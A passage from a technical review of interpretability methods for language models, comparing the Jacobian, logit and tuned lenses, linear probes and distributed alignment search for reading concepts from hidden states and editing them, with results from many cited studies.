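But an average can settle quickly and still be unlike any of the things averaged. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, compared the singular values of individual Jacobians with those of their average in four open models, and found clear differences. They also show which directions the average preserves. For a direction v of length one, the length of Jv is the product of three factors:

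- the average size of the effect of a small change along v,
- the consistency of the effect across later tokens,
- the consistency of the effect across contexts.

Both consistencies lie between 0 and 1. A direction with an average effect of 4 and both consistencies at 0.5 has the same weight in the lens as a fully consistent direction with an effect of 1. If a direction pushes the final hidden state one way in half of all contexts and equally far the opposite way in the other half, the average is zero. The direction is then absent from the lens, even though editing along it would change the output on every text.

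These factors do not include the variance of the hidden state along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction with a large weight in the lens can account for almost any share of the variance. Causal basis extraction ranks directions by influence, which depends heavily on variance, so the two methods can pick out very different directions even if both describe the model correctly.

An experiment on Claude shows how much the effect of one direction can depend on the task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish that never named its language, then replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one at the tokens of the question. The model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The pattern held across eight passages, and the lens showed the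 name of the language about equally often for both kinds of task. A single average matrix can't represent this difference, because it assigns the same effect to the same change in the hidden state whatever the task.

The average also weights pairs of tokens very unequally. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the derivative for each pair and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many of the largest values come from pairs whose two tokens are the same or close together, a pattern they call short horizons. Others involve a few special tokens that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The lens therefore captures less of what the model might say later than its definition suggests.

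Yan and colleagues then built the lens from only the 20% of pairs with the largest derivatives. It showed the concept in an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7, so the other pairs had mostly added noise. With only the top 1% of pairs, the average fell to 16.5. They describe the work as still in progress, and they tested the lens for reading but not for editing.

Yan and colleagues also interpret the Jacobian lens as an approximation to the best linear readout, using the earlier theorem about Gaussian hidden states. Ostrow and colleagues reject this account because real hidden states have heavy tails and a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues' measurements partly support this objection, since they show larger errors in early layers. If the approximation were exact for the states of real transformers, the Jacobian lens and a least-squares fit to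 the same target would have the same directions, so the choice between derivatives and regression would not matter.

One response to the problem of averaging is to group similar hidden states first. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, the J++ lens, which averages the derivatives separately within eight clusters and then combines the eight matrices, using weights fitted so that the lens displays known intermediate concepts. This improved the readouts, but it also means the lens is partly selected for the quality of its readouts, which a plain average of derivatives avoids. The final lens is still one matrix per layer and can't adapt to the task either.

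### Small changes and large edits

The Jacobian lens is built from derivatives, which describe infinitesimal changes, but a swap is not small. The relation maps of Hernandez and colleagues, also built from derivatives, pointed in useful directions but underestimated the size of large changes. The Jacobian lens could have the same fault and still pass the tests on Claude. The ablation test measures how much the output changes, and the swap test checks whether the answer becomes the intended one. Neither compares the change the lens predicts with the actual change in the model's output. Stimulus-response alignment makes that comparison for the direction of the change.

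Doubling the strength of the swap made it succeed more often in one experiment. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged pairs of countries, months, animals or number words in prompts that applied sixteen functions to them. Swapping "France" for "China", for example, should change the capital, the language and the continent. The standard swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials and the double-strength swap in 101. Swaps were most likely to succeed when the original hidden state was well aligned with the source concept's direction. They worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or it may represent them along directions that differ from those of the number tokens.

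The invited reviewer expected errors in the directions to matter more for editing than for reading. If a lens direction captures only part of a concept, ablating it leaves the rest in place. A stronger edit can compensate, but it also adds more of whatever else the direction contains.

### Replications and negative results

An informal attempt to replicate the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 had a negative result. On 60 prompts, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small, and it did no better than the logit lens at 22 of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium. It was also worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead. Building the lens from 150 prompts instead of 30 made little difference.

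The next-token result agrees with Anthropic's own finding that the Jacobian lens is a poor predictor of the output. The result for later tokens is harder to reconcile with the lens's design, which includes effects on those tokens, although a missing constant could worsen its predictions there too. The attempt did not test intermediate concepts or edits, so it provides no evidence about the main advantages claimed for the lens. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2.

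A replication in the invited review was more successful. It used a lens built from only 25 prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced several of the experiments, including swaps of intermediate concepts.

Wang and Reid's results are a more serious challenge to using the lens for editing. In Pythia-2.8B, the Jacobian lens recovered concepts better than both alternatives on all six sets of prompts, but swaps along its directions gave the intended answer on only 3 of 80 questions. None of the three was among the 19 questions the unedited model had answered correctly.

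The model's limited ability could be part of the explanation. If a model rarely completes two-hop questions, it has no reliable second step for the edit to redirect. In an earlier study, Wang and Reid used a somewhat different edit on Qwen 3.6 27B and obtained the intended answer on 47 of 90 two-hop questions.

The swap itself may also be at fault. Wang and Reid point out that for two directions of equal length, swapping the coordinates is a reflection and doesn't always move the hidden state towards the target. If the source coordinate is −1 and the target coordinate is 0, the swap gives h − (vₜ − vₛ), a step away from the target. Applying the same swap twice also restores the original state, so swapping the current coordinates at one layer and again at the next could largely undo the edit. Gurnee and colleagues describe several of their swaps as clamped, which suggests that they held the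 coordinates at chosen values instead.

Wang and Reid propose an edit that always points from the source towards the target. With directions a and b of length one for the source and the target, it is

h′ = h + |a·h| (b − a)

In the first test, a simple task, the model was about to name a member of some category, such as a country, and the edit was meant to bring a different member into the model's top five predictions. In both Mamba-2 and Nemotron 3.5, which combines recurrent layers with attention, the edit changed the residual stream and the recurrent state together.

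| Model | Exchange of coordinates | Edit towards the target |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 61% | 75% |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 21% | 100% |

The new edit also made larger changes in some cases, so the table doesn't show that it is more effective for a given size of edit.

Success on this task did not carry over to questions that required a second step. In a question about a first name, for example, an edit from "Einstein" to "Newton" should change the answer to "Isaac". When the exchange of coordinates failed, the model usually kept its original answer. With the edit towards the target, it often output the new concept, the equivalent of answering "Newton". The direction could make the model output the word without making it use the concept in the rest of the calculation.

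In Nemotron 3.5, edits based on Jacobian directions strongly affected which word the model named, even though the Jacobian lens for the residual stream beat the logit lens on only one of the six sets of prompts. This is a partial counterexample to the idea that a lens must recover concepts well before edits based on it can work. It is only partial because the edits also changed the recurrent state, so they did not depend on the residual-stream lens alone. Across these models, the score for recovering concepts did not reliably predict what an edit would achieve.

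*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a smaller study of the 7-billion-parameter model Minerva, similarly concludes that the Jacobian lens is more useful for reading than for intervention. It used the lens to find and remove directions associated with false statements in a prompt. The intervention covered 25 prompts, 18 of them from a single category, and made the answer worse in 3 cases. With so few prompts, the study can't establish how general this is.

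## Directions that set an output and directions that later tokens read

An edit can put a word directly into a model's output, or it can change information the model then uses to compute its answer. Both effects are causal, but a lens direction that works for one can be useless for the other. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu tested the two separately with their viewer *MicroLens* on Gemma-3-4B-it, an open chat model with 34 layers and hidden states of 2,560 entries. They compared the logit lens with a published Jacobian lens, whose matrix averages derivatives over general text.

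### Two ways to get "Tokyo"

One of their prompts gives five countries with their capitals and then asks about France. The model answers "Paris". A researcher who wants "Tokyo" instead can push the hidden state at the last token, where the model predicts its answer, towards "Tokyo":

h′ = h + α‖h‖ d

Here d is the lens direction for "Tokyo", scaled to length one, and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state. The experiments used α = 1, so the added vector was as long as the hidden state.

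The other way is to swap "France" for "Japan" at the token "France" and let the model find the capital. With a and b as the directions of length one for the old and new country, the swap is

h′ = h − (a·h) a + s |a·h| b

The strength s was 2, so if the component along "France" is 3, the edit removes it and then adds 6 along "Japan". When the two directions overlap, the second step also adds to the component along "France". At a cosine of 0.5, that component returns to 3, and the component along "Japan" rises by a net 4.5.

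A word's direction is its row of the unembedding, u, for the logit lens and Jᵀu for the Jacobian lens, where J is the lens matrix of the layer. Zahedi and colleagues also made random edits and copied the whole hidden state from a prompt with "Japan" in place of "France". The copy contains everything the model computes at that token for the new country, so its effect serves as an upper limit for the effect of the swap.

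Each edit changed one token at one layer. The tasks covered capitals, the companies behind products, antonyms and English-to-French translation. Each condition had 25 to 100 items that used single-token words and that the unedited model answered correctly.

### The better direction for each edit

The first two columns of results give the layer from which a push made the intended word the top prediction for at least 90 per cent of items. The last two give success rates at the best layer.

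| Task | Push, logit lens | Push, Jacobian lens | Swap, Jacobian lens | Copy of the whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | Layer 7 | Layer 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | Layer 6 | Layer 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Antonym | Layer 7 | Layer 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | Layer 8 | Layer 27 | 1% | 88% |

The logit lens was far better for pushes. At its best layer for each task (between 7 and 9), it succeeded on every item, while the Jacobian lens succeeded on at most 7 per cent. Random pushes never succeeded on more than 4 per cent of items.

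The order was reversed for swaps on the two factual tasks. The Jacobian lens did best at layers 20 and 21, where the logit lens succeeded on 2 per cent of the country pairs and 16 per cent of the product pairs. Random edits of the same size as the Jacobian swap succeeded on at most 1 per cent. Choosing the best layer on half the pairs and scoring the other half changed the success rates by at most 5 percentage points.

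On a separate set of 20 pairs per task, the Jacobian swap achieved 79 and 62 per cent of what copying achieved at the same layer. When the swap failed, the model usually kept its original answer. The swap moves the hidden state by only 1 to 5 per cent of its length, which may explain part of the shortfall.

Barez and colleagues prefer the Jacobian lens for interventions. The factual swaps on Gemma fit that preference, but through most of the network the logit lens is better for setting the next word.

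### Why the two directions differ

The average cosine between a word's two directions, over 203 words, was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. The two directions are therefore nearly unrelated in the early layers.

These cosines account for much of the push result. A push's direct effect on a word's logit is the part that doesn't depend on how later layers respond. For pushes of equal length, this effect is proportional to the cosine between the push and the word's unembedding row. A push along the Jacobian direction therefore has, on average, 6 per cent of the direct effect of an equally long push along the logit lens direction at layer 8, and 79 per cent at layer 33.

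Zahedi and colleagues describe the Jacobian direction as one that later layers usually turn into the word, so it is an input to further computation rather than an answer. The failed pushes are still surprising, because the Jacobian lens is built to find the small edits that raise a word's logit most. They may have failed because the lens's average includes effects on later tokens, which cannot help at the last token of the prompt, and because the pushes were far too large for a derivative to describe their effects reliably. Testing smaller pushes, and pushes with a Jacobian lens restricted to same-token effects, would show how much each factor contributes.

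### The same contrast with images

The Gemma experiment leaves two other questions open. The logit lens swap may have failed because the edit was too small, since its size depends on how much of the old word's direction the hidden state contains. Also, all the pushes were at the last token and all the swaps were at the entity, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the kind of edit from the effect of the token where it was made.

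*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains a small network to turn images into vectors that a frozen, text-only language model takes in like tokens. In a GLM model with 743 billion parameters, the researchers added the Jacobian direction for "cat" at the image tokens that showed a dog. The added vector was 20 per cent as long as the average hidden state there. The logit of "cat" overtook that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 cases, and the model's written answers changed to "cat".

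At the same length, the unembedding row for "cat", a random direction, and the difference between average hidden states for cats and dogs each changed at most one case, so length can't explain the unembedding row's failure. This edit was an addition rather than a swap, so the Jacobian direction's advantage doesn't depend on the swap formula. Adding the same direction at the text of the question changed no answers, so the choice of token does matter. After the edit at the image tokens, the model still gave the dog's correct colour in 11 of 12 cases.

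The result did not replicate in three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They answered the image questions correctly, but the edit changed at most 1 of 12 answers at any strength. They differ from the GLM model in family, training task and size, so the cause is unknown.

### The handoff

On Gemma, every swap at the entity's token stopped working after layer 21 or 22, and so did copying the whole hidden state. Copying the state from a prompt about Japan into one about Russia made the model answer "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but from layer 22 on it answered "Moscow".

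Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff. They think attention has already moved the information to later tokens by then, and Hernandez and colleagues gave the same explanation for late edits to a subject. A failed swap above the handoff is therefore not evidence against a lens. Researchers can locate the handoff before testing a direction by copying whole states one layer at a time.

### Words that the Jacobian lens does not show

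The failures on antonyms and translation have a different cause. Copying succeeded on 80 to 88 per cent of these items, so the hidden state at the word's token contained the necessary information. But swaps with either lens succeeded on at most 7 per cent.

The Jacobian lens does not show these words at their own tokens until late layers. It ranks a country first or second at the country's token from layer 1 on, but at layer 4 it ranks the words from the antonym and translation tasks only about 200th. It also does not show most of what copying a state changes. When Zahedi and colleagues copied a new country's state at layer 12, in 65 per cent of cases the country was among the five words whose scores rose most. Ranked by the same rise in score, a new word was about 1,100th in the antonym task and about 2,100th in the translation task.

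One proposed explanation is that averaging preserves only consistent effects, and a word with many meanings has few consistent effects until context selects one meaning, at around layer 16. In support of this, words with more senses in the dictionary database WordNet, which lists 24 for "flat" and one for "decorative", had worse ranks at layer 4. The correlations were 0.45 for antonyms and 0.71 for translation. However, common words tend to have more senses, so frequency could account for part of the relationship.

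A swap can work only at a layer where the lens already shows both words and the handoff has not yet happened. In the antonym task, swapping "undue" for "rural" at strength 4 gave "urban", but only at layers 18 to 20, and none of the other 99 antonym pairs worked. For "comfortable", no such layer exists, because the word first enters the lens's top five at layer 23, after the handoff. Before trying a swap, a researcher can check whether it could work by reading the word with the lens at its own token.

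### Readable at two tokens, used at one

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" requires an intermediate step, "Texas". Zahedi and colleagues wrote 46 such prompts about American cities and 51 about cities elsewhere, where the intermediate step is a country. Gemma answered 25 of the 46 and 30 of the 51 correctly, and in most of its errors it gave the state or country instead.

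"Texas" is readable at both the city's token and the last token. At the city's token, the state is among the Jacobian lens's top five words from a median of layer 7, but it doesn't enter the logit lens's top five until layer 22. At the last token, the Jacobian lens shows the state from about layer 23 and the capital from about layer 27, which suggests that the model recalls the state there and then works out its capital.

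Edits contradict this reading. Swapping "Texas" for "California" at the token "Dallas" makes the model answer "Sacramento". With Jacobian directions at strength 4, such swaps produced the new capital for 92 per cent of American pairs and 98 per cent of non-American pairs, as often as copying the whole hidden state. Logit lens directions produced it for 38 and 25 per cent. Swapping the city itself, "Dallas" for "Oakland", worked for 65 and 85 per cent, less often than swapping the state or country.

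The same swap at the last token produced the new capital for at most 8 per cent of the American pairs and 22 per cent of the others. In the Dallas prompt, it made the model answer "California". By these layers, a word's Jacobian direction has moved closer to its unembedding row, so the swap may work partly by directly raising the new word's logit.

Copying the city token's whole hidden state from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect afterwards. Copying the last token's hidden state had no effect up to layer 24 and changed the answer afterwards. The last token therefore holds the information that determines the answer from layer 25 on, but changing its "Texas" component does not redirect the calculation. Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the U.S. state represented at the city's token and not from the copy at the last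 token. A narrower conclusion is safer, because the model could also represent the U.S. state at the last token along a direction that the Jacobian lens does not capture.

The order of readouts can also mislead in the other direction, as it does for the cities outside America. Swapping the country at the city's token changed the answer almost every time, even though the capital appeared no later than the country at the last token in 77 per cent of cases. That order alone would suggest that the model had memorised the capital for each city and skipped the country.

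The choice of token may also help explain Wang and Reid's finding that a model often names a new concept without using it. One of their edits on Pythia-2.8B brought the new word into the top five in all 399 naming trials but gave the new answer on only 9 of 90 two-hop questions. They edited every token of the prompt, including the last. On Gemma, a swap at the last token can make the model output the intermediate word. Repeating Wang and Reid's edit with the last token left unedited would test this explanation. Gurnee and colleagues also swapped at every token and still redirected more than half of the two-hop answers on Claude, so editing the last token does not always prevent success.

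### What the tuned lens would probably do

Zahedi and colleagues did not test the tuned lens, so its behaviour on these edits can only be inferred. The tuned lens's direction for a token is Aᵀu, where A is the translator's matrix. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses this direction to score what attention heads add to the residual stream.

On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the early translators were close to the identity, and the tuned lens's directions had a cosine of about 0.9 with the logit lens's. If Gemma's early translators are equally close to the identity, the tuned lens should behave like the logit lens up to about layer 11. Pushes would then succeed from around layers 6 to 8, with about 90 per cent of the logit lens's direct effect, and swaps at these layers would mostly fail.

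The best layers for swaps, 20 and 21, are about 60 per cent of the way through Gemma, where the near-identity finding no longer applies. By the earlier argument about "Mars", the translator's direction for "France" should reflect whether the model is about to output "France". That matters little here, because the next token in these prompts is a line break. The tuned lens would therefore probably do worse than the Jacobian lens on swaps, as it did on Claude, but this argument is no guide to whether it would beat the logit lens's 2 and 16 per cent.

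To check this, one could train translators on Gemma-3-4B-it and repeat both edits at every layer on the same items, with random edits and copying as controls. The swaps should have equal lengths for all three lenses. Measuring the cosine of Aᵀu with u and with Jᵀu at each layer would show whether the matrices are close to the identity. If early pushes succeeded but middle-layer swaps failed, that would mean the translator mainly supplies directions for setting an output. If the translator's swaps at layers 20 and 21 succeeded as often as the Jacobian lens's, training on next-token predictions would be enough to find directions that later tokens read.

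## Linear readouts trained with and without interventions

How researchers fit a linear map partly determines whether its directions are useful for editing. Probes are convenient for studying this because each probe reads a single property, so researchers can work out the correct effect of an edit in advance. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to the same hidden states with different penalties on the weights, then compared them with directions learned from the outcomes of edits. Editing with the probes that had the lowest reading error had almost no effect on the output.

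### Two tasks with known answers

One task uses a hidden Markov model, a random process whose current state an observer cannot see. The process has three states. At each step it may change state, then emits one of three symbols. An observer can use the symbols so far to calculate the probability of each state. These probabilities are called the belief, and they determine the exact probability of each next symbol. For example, suppose each state persists with probability 0.9 and emits its own symbol with probability 0.85, with the remaining probability split evenly in each case. A belief of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) then gives the first symbol a probability of 0.64.

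Emneby and colleagues took a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained to predict the symbols. They fitted probes on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols to read the belief from the hidden state at the final normalisation. They then used the probe's pseudoinverse to compute an edit that would move the belief by a chosen amount, and compared the transformer's new output with the correct probabilities for the new belief.

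The other task uses Llama-2-7B and the birth years of 8,000 people. The prompt gives a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit is the decade. The probe reads the birth year at the last token of the name, after layer 8. An edit replaces the component along the probe's direction with another person's. If the first person was born in the 1920s and the other in the 1980s, the digit should change from 2 to 8. Emneby and colleagues measured the output as the average of the ten digits, weighted by the model's probabilities. In both tasks, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the output after an edit and the correct output.

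### Distributed alignment search

The directions learned from edits came from distributed alignment search. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, developed this method to test whether a network computes the same intermediate variables as a simple algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Choose an algorithm with an intermediate variable, a layer of the network that might hold the variable, and a number of dimensions k.
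2. Draw two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would answer for the base if its variable had the value from the source.
3. Run the network on both inputs and multiply their hidden states at the chosen layer by a rotation matrix.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the source. Rotate the result back and run the remaining layers.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer and adjust the rotation matrix by gradient descent. The network's own weights stay fixed.
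6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on many pairs. Then measure the share of edits after which the network gives the algorithm's answer, called the interchange intervention accuracy.

One of their examples is a network that decides whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its hidden state is the input rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The input (0, 1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). If h₁ represented the first input, copying it from the second state into the first would make the answer "true", but the sum is only 1.54. Undoing the rotation before copying the first coordinate gives (1, 1), and rotating the result again gives a sum of 1.88, so the network answers "true". Distributed alignment search has to find this rotation by training.

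Geiger and colleagues also trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation (equal or unequal). The learned rotation reached 100 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent for the best groups of individual neurons found by brute-force search. They also learned rotations for untrained networks that answered at chance. This failed when the hidden layer was small, but accuracy rose when the layer was far larger than the 16-entry input. A large enough space can therefore contain, by accident, directions that control the output.

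A proposed mechanism can also score perfectly when the model actually uses a simpler one. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, 256 dimensions seemed to store whether one word implied another, as "dog" implies "mammal". A further search split these dimensions almost perfectly into parts that stored the identities of the two words.

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extends the method to learn this number. For the comparison with probes, Emneby and colleagues trained a plane for the beliefs and a single direction for the birth year.

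### What the penalty changes

The penalised probes in the table are ridge regressions. Emneby and colleagues fitted them only to read the property, but chose the penalty strength that gave the lowest intervention loss.

| Task | Direction | Reading error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the direction learned from edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Probe without penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
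| Beliefs | Penalised probe | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| Beliefs | Learned from edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Birth decade | Probe without penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Birth decade | Penalised probe | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| Birth decade | Learned from edits | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

With no edit, the model's intervention loss on the birth decade is 13.7. The penalised probe roughly halves this loss, so even the better directions give only partial control. As the penalty increases, the reading error keeps rising, while the intervention loss falls and then rises again.

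Testing the probes on new data reveals the problem in one task but not the other. With a fifth of the names held out, the unpenalised birth-year probe had an error of 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on the new names. The penalised probe's error went from 0.27 to 0.28. On held-out symbol sequences, however, the unpenalised probe still read the belief about ten times more accurately than the penalised one, although edits with it had no effect. Reading accuracy can also be nearly the same for every penalty. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) varied the penalty on a hallucination probe by a factor of 10,000, and the probe's detection score changed by at most 0.8 per cent.

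The algebra is simplest along the principal components of the hidden states, which are uncorrelated with each other. The probe's weight on each component is

w = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

where λ is the strength of the penalty and n the number of examples. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant component has a small covariance with the property, of about σᵥσ_f/√n. Here σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the property. Without a penalty, the component's weight is therefore about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), which grows as its variance shrinks.

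When a linear readout is trained without regularization on 8,000 examples of a property with a standard deviation of 1, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 typically gets a weight of 1.1. A relevant component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the property gets only 0.25. Regularization with λ = 10,000, the strength chosen for the birth year, reduces the irrelevant component's weight to 0.0001 and the relevant one's only to 0.19.

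In the earlier example with correlated coordinates, a penalty did harm by moving weight onto a coordinate that the model ignored. A penalty can help or do harm because it suppresses components that barely vary but also favours components with high variance, whether or not the model uses them. This may be why the intervention loss rises again when the penalty is too strong.

With a very strong penalty, the weights become proportional to the covariances, so the probe's direction changes from a filter to a pattern. Sadeghi and Becker used a penalty of the same form to construct their series of directions between a classifier and the difference of means. Detection was best with a penalty close to the average variance per dimension within a class, while steering was best at 10 to 316 times that value.

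Sampling noise cannot explain the failure on beliefs, because the data included every possible sequence. Nor can information from other tokens, since no attention layer follows the final normalisation. Emneby and colleagues do not establish the source of the small covariances. In the belief task, a single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 per cent of the unpenalised probe's squared weight.

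### Causal operativity

To test whether the model uses the components that a probe relies on, Emneby and colleagues measured each component's causal operativity. This is the average absolute change in the output when the component's value is copied from one input to another. In both tasks, the unpenalised probe put most of its weight on components with almost no operativity, and the penalised probe gave more weight to components with high operativity.

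Components that have no effect individually might still have one together. Emneby and colleagues therefore ran distributed alignment search within the 100 components that had the largest weights in the unpenalised birth-year probe. They found no direction in that space that changed the decade. These components held only about 35 per cent of the probe's squared weight, so the search left out most of that weight.

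Operativity, like influence, depends on variance. Two people's values typically differ by about 0.2 along the unpenalised birth-year direction, compared with 2.8 along the penalised one. Edits along the unpenalised direction were therefore about 14 times shorter, and longer ones might have had some effect. The probe is still a poor guide to editing, because by its readout the short edits should have been enough.

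The penalised probe puts little weight on the largest principal component of the Llama hidden states, which has a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times that of the probe's direction. The probe's success therefore does not come merely from aligning with the direction of greatest variance.

### Readable long before editable

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked when during training a probe can first read a property from a model's hidden state, and when edits along the probe's direction start to work. The study covered six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. It used four kinds of task, including prompts with distracting cues and prompts whose answer conflicted with a learned expectation. For each model, checkpoint and task, Xun trained a probe to read a variable related to the answer, then added the probe's direction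 to the hidden state and measured how the model's score for the correct answer changed.

Probes could read the variable from the first checkpoint in every model. Given one example with each label, they ranked the two correctly at least 99 per cent of the time. The models' own answer scores took much longer to separate the examples. In the 12-billion-parameter model, these scores ranked 52 per cent of pairs correctly at the first checkpoint and passed 90 per cent only at the last.

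Edits almost never started to work. Xun compared each edit with edits of the same length in random directions at the same place. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random edits' average. Four of the other five edits made the answer worse, all within the first 2,000 steps. The fifth helped in the largest model at step 8,000 but no longer worked at step 16,000. About two of the 48 results would fall outside this range by chance, so one helpful edit is weak evidence that the edits work.

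In the cases where the edits had no effect, changing their strength made no difference. The variable did not fade from the hidden state either. In the largest model, the typical size of the component along the probe's direction grew 57-fold during training, yet the output barely responded to edits along it. Xun also checked whether any two checkpoints had identical weights, which revealed a corrupted public copy of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. A replication on two OLMo-2 models gave weaker results in the same direction.

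The checkpoints begin at step 1,000, so the study does not show how much of the readability comes from training. An untrained network's hidden states also carry information about the words in the prompt, and a probe might read the variable from that information. Xun edited only along the probes' weights, at a single place in the network. The results on penalties suggest that directions fitted differently might have done better. The study is strong evidence against editing with these probes, but it doesn't show that the models were hard to steer.

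### A number held back for the next digit

A direction can have little effect on the next token and still control a later one. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found such directions in Gemma4-12B-it, a model that accepts text and images and writes numbers one digit at a time. They gave it additions and subtractions with answers below 100, as text or pictures. Using distributed alignment search, they found 22 dimensions at the last prompt token, after layer 43 of 48. Copying the values in these dimensions from another problem made the model write that problem's answer in 69 to 86 per cent of cases.

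They then split the 22 dimensions using the unembedding vectors of the ten digits. Nine dimensions contain all the overlap with the differences between these vectors, so only those nine can directly affect which digit comes next. The other 13 are orthogonal to all the differences, so editing them can affect the choice of digit only through later computation. Copying these 13 alone produced the other problem's full answer in only 3 to 6 per cent of cases.

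The role of the other 13 dimensions appeared when the researchers combined two sources. In a problem with the answer 31, for example, they could copy the nine readout dimensions from a problem with the answer 52 and the other 13 from a problem with the answer 57. The model wrote the equivalent of 57 in 69 per cent of such trials and the equivalent of 52 in 4 per cent. The first digit was unaffected. When the researchers supplied the first digit themselves, the digit from the 13 dimensions became the top prediction for the next position in 77.6 per cent of cases.

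The information reaches the second digit through attention. At the position where the model predicts that digit, the edit had almost no effect on the digit readout after layer 44 but a strong effect at layer 45, once attention had read the edited state at the previous token. Juan and colleagues found the same pattern in Ministral-3-14B.

### Maps that fit edits without describing the model

All of this work uses directions learned from edits as a reference point, but a map that succeeds on edits may not describe the model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rotation in distributed alignment search with an arbitrary invertible function and proves that, under a few assumptions, such a function can match any network to any algorithm.

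The proof's most important assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible function can then identify both inputs from their hidden states and return a state that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The proof also assumes that every answer is reachable from every layer and that the network solves the task.

In experiments, even the last condition was unnecessary. The task was to name the recipient in sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. Nonlinear maps reached nearly perfect accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around step 3,000, the most flexible map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint. A linear map's accuracy followed the model's own progress more closely. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences contained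 names that were not in the training sentences, so testing on new names can expose this kind of overfitting.

Restricting the search to linear maps reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a map can combine two directions that are unrelated in the model. Suppose one coordinate stores the gender of a sentence's subject, as −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. A second coordinate makes the verb plural when positive, and is −0.5 for both subjects. The hidden states for "man" and "woman" are then (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5).

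Copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2 from the "woman" sentence into the "man" sentence adds (1, 1) and gives (0, 0.5), so "is" becomes "are". The edit makes the subject's gender appear to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender that way.

The researchers found such a direction in a real model, Pythia-1B, using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same kind of map seemed to locate the carried 1 in two-digit additions. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random dimensions left it at 99.1, so the model evidently could add without them. But other parts of a network can compensate for an ablation, so this is strong evidence, not proof, that the model doesn't normally use those dimensions to add.

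### From probes to translators

None of these studies fitted a translator for a whole vocabulary, so we can only infer how their findings apply to the tuned lens. The difficulty with low-variance directions should still arise, but in a different form. A translator trains on about 65 million tokens instead of 8,000 names, which would make the random weights about 90 times smaller if the tokens were independent. Weight decay also keeps a translator close to the logit lens in directions that barely vary, so its weights there would reflect the logit lens more than sampling noise.

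The advice to use a stronger penalty should not apply to the tuned lens, because a very strong penalty turns it into the logit lens rather than into a pattern, as it does a probe. The way Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty could still apply. One could train translators with several penalties and keep the translator that best predicts the model's response to edits. Whether this would produce better directions remains to be tested.

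Xun's result is harder to extend to translators because they are trained to match the model's output. A probe is trained on labels, so it can read a property that doesn't affect that output. A translator is less likely to rely on such a property, although it can still use directions that only predict what other tokens will contribute. Fitting translators at several checkpoints and editing along their directions would show whether they have the same delay.

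The finding about later digits probably applies more directly to translators. If we ignore normalisation, an edit in the 13 dimensions does not change the logit lens's relative digit scores. Training a translator on the next token does little to make it use these dimensions, because they hardly affect that token. The Jacobian lens averages effects on later tokens as well, so it could include these dimensions. Juan and colleagues also found that dimensions learned from text worked only about half as well on images of the same operation, until they rotated and rescaled the dimensions. A translator uses a single matrix per layer for all inputs, so directions that work on one kind of input may be wrong for another.

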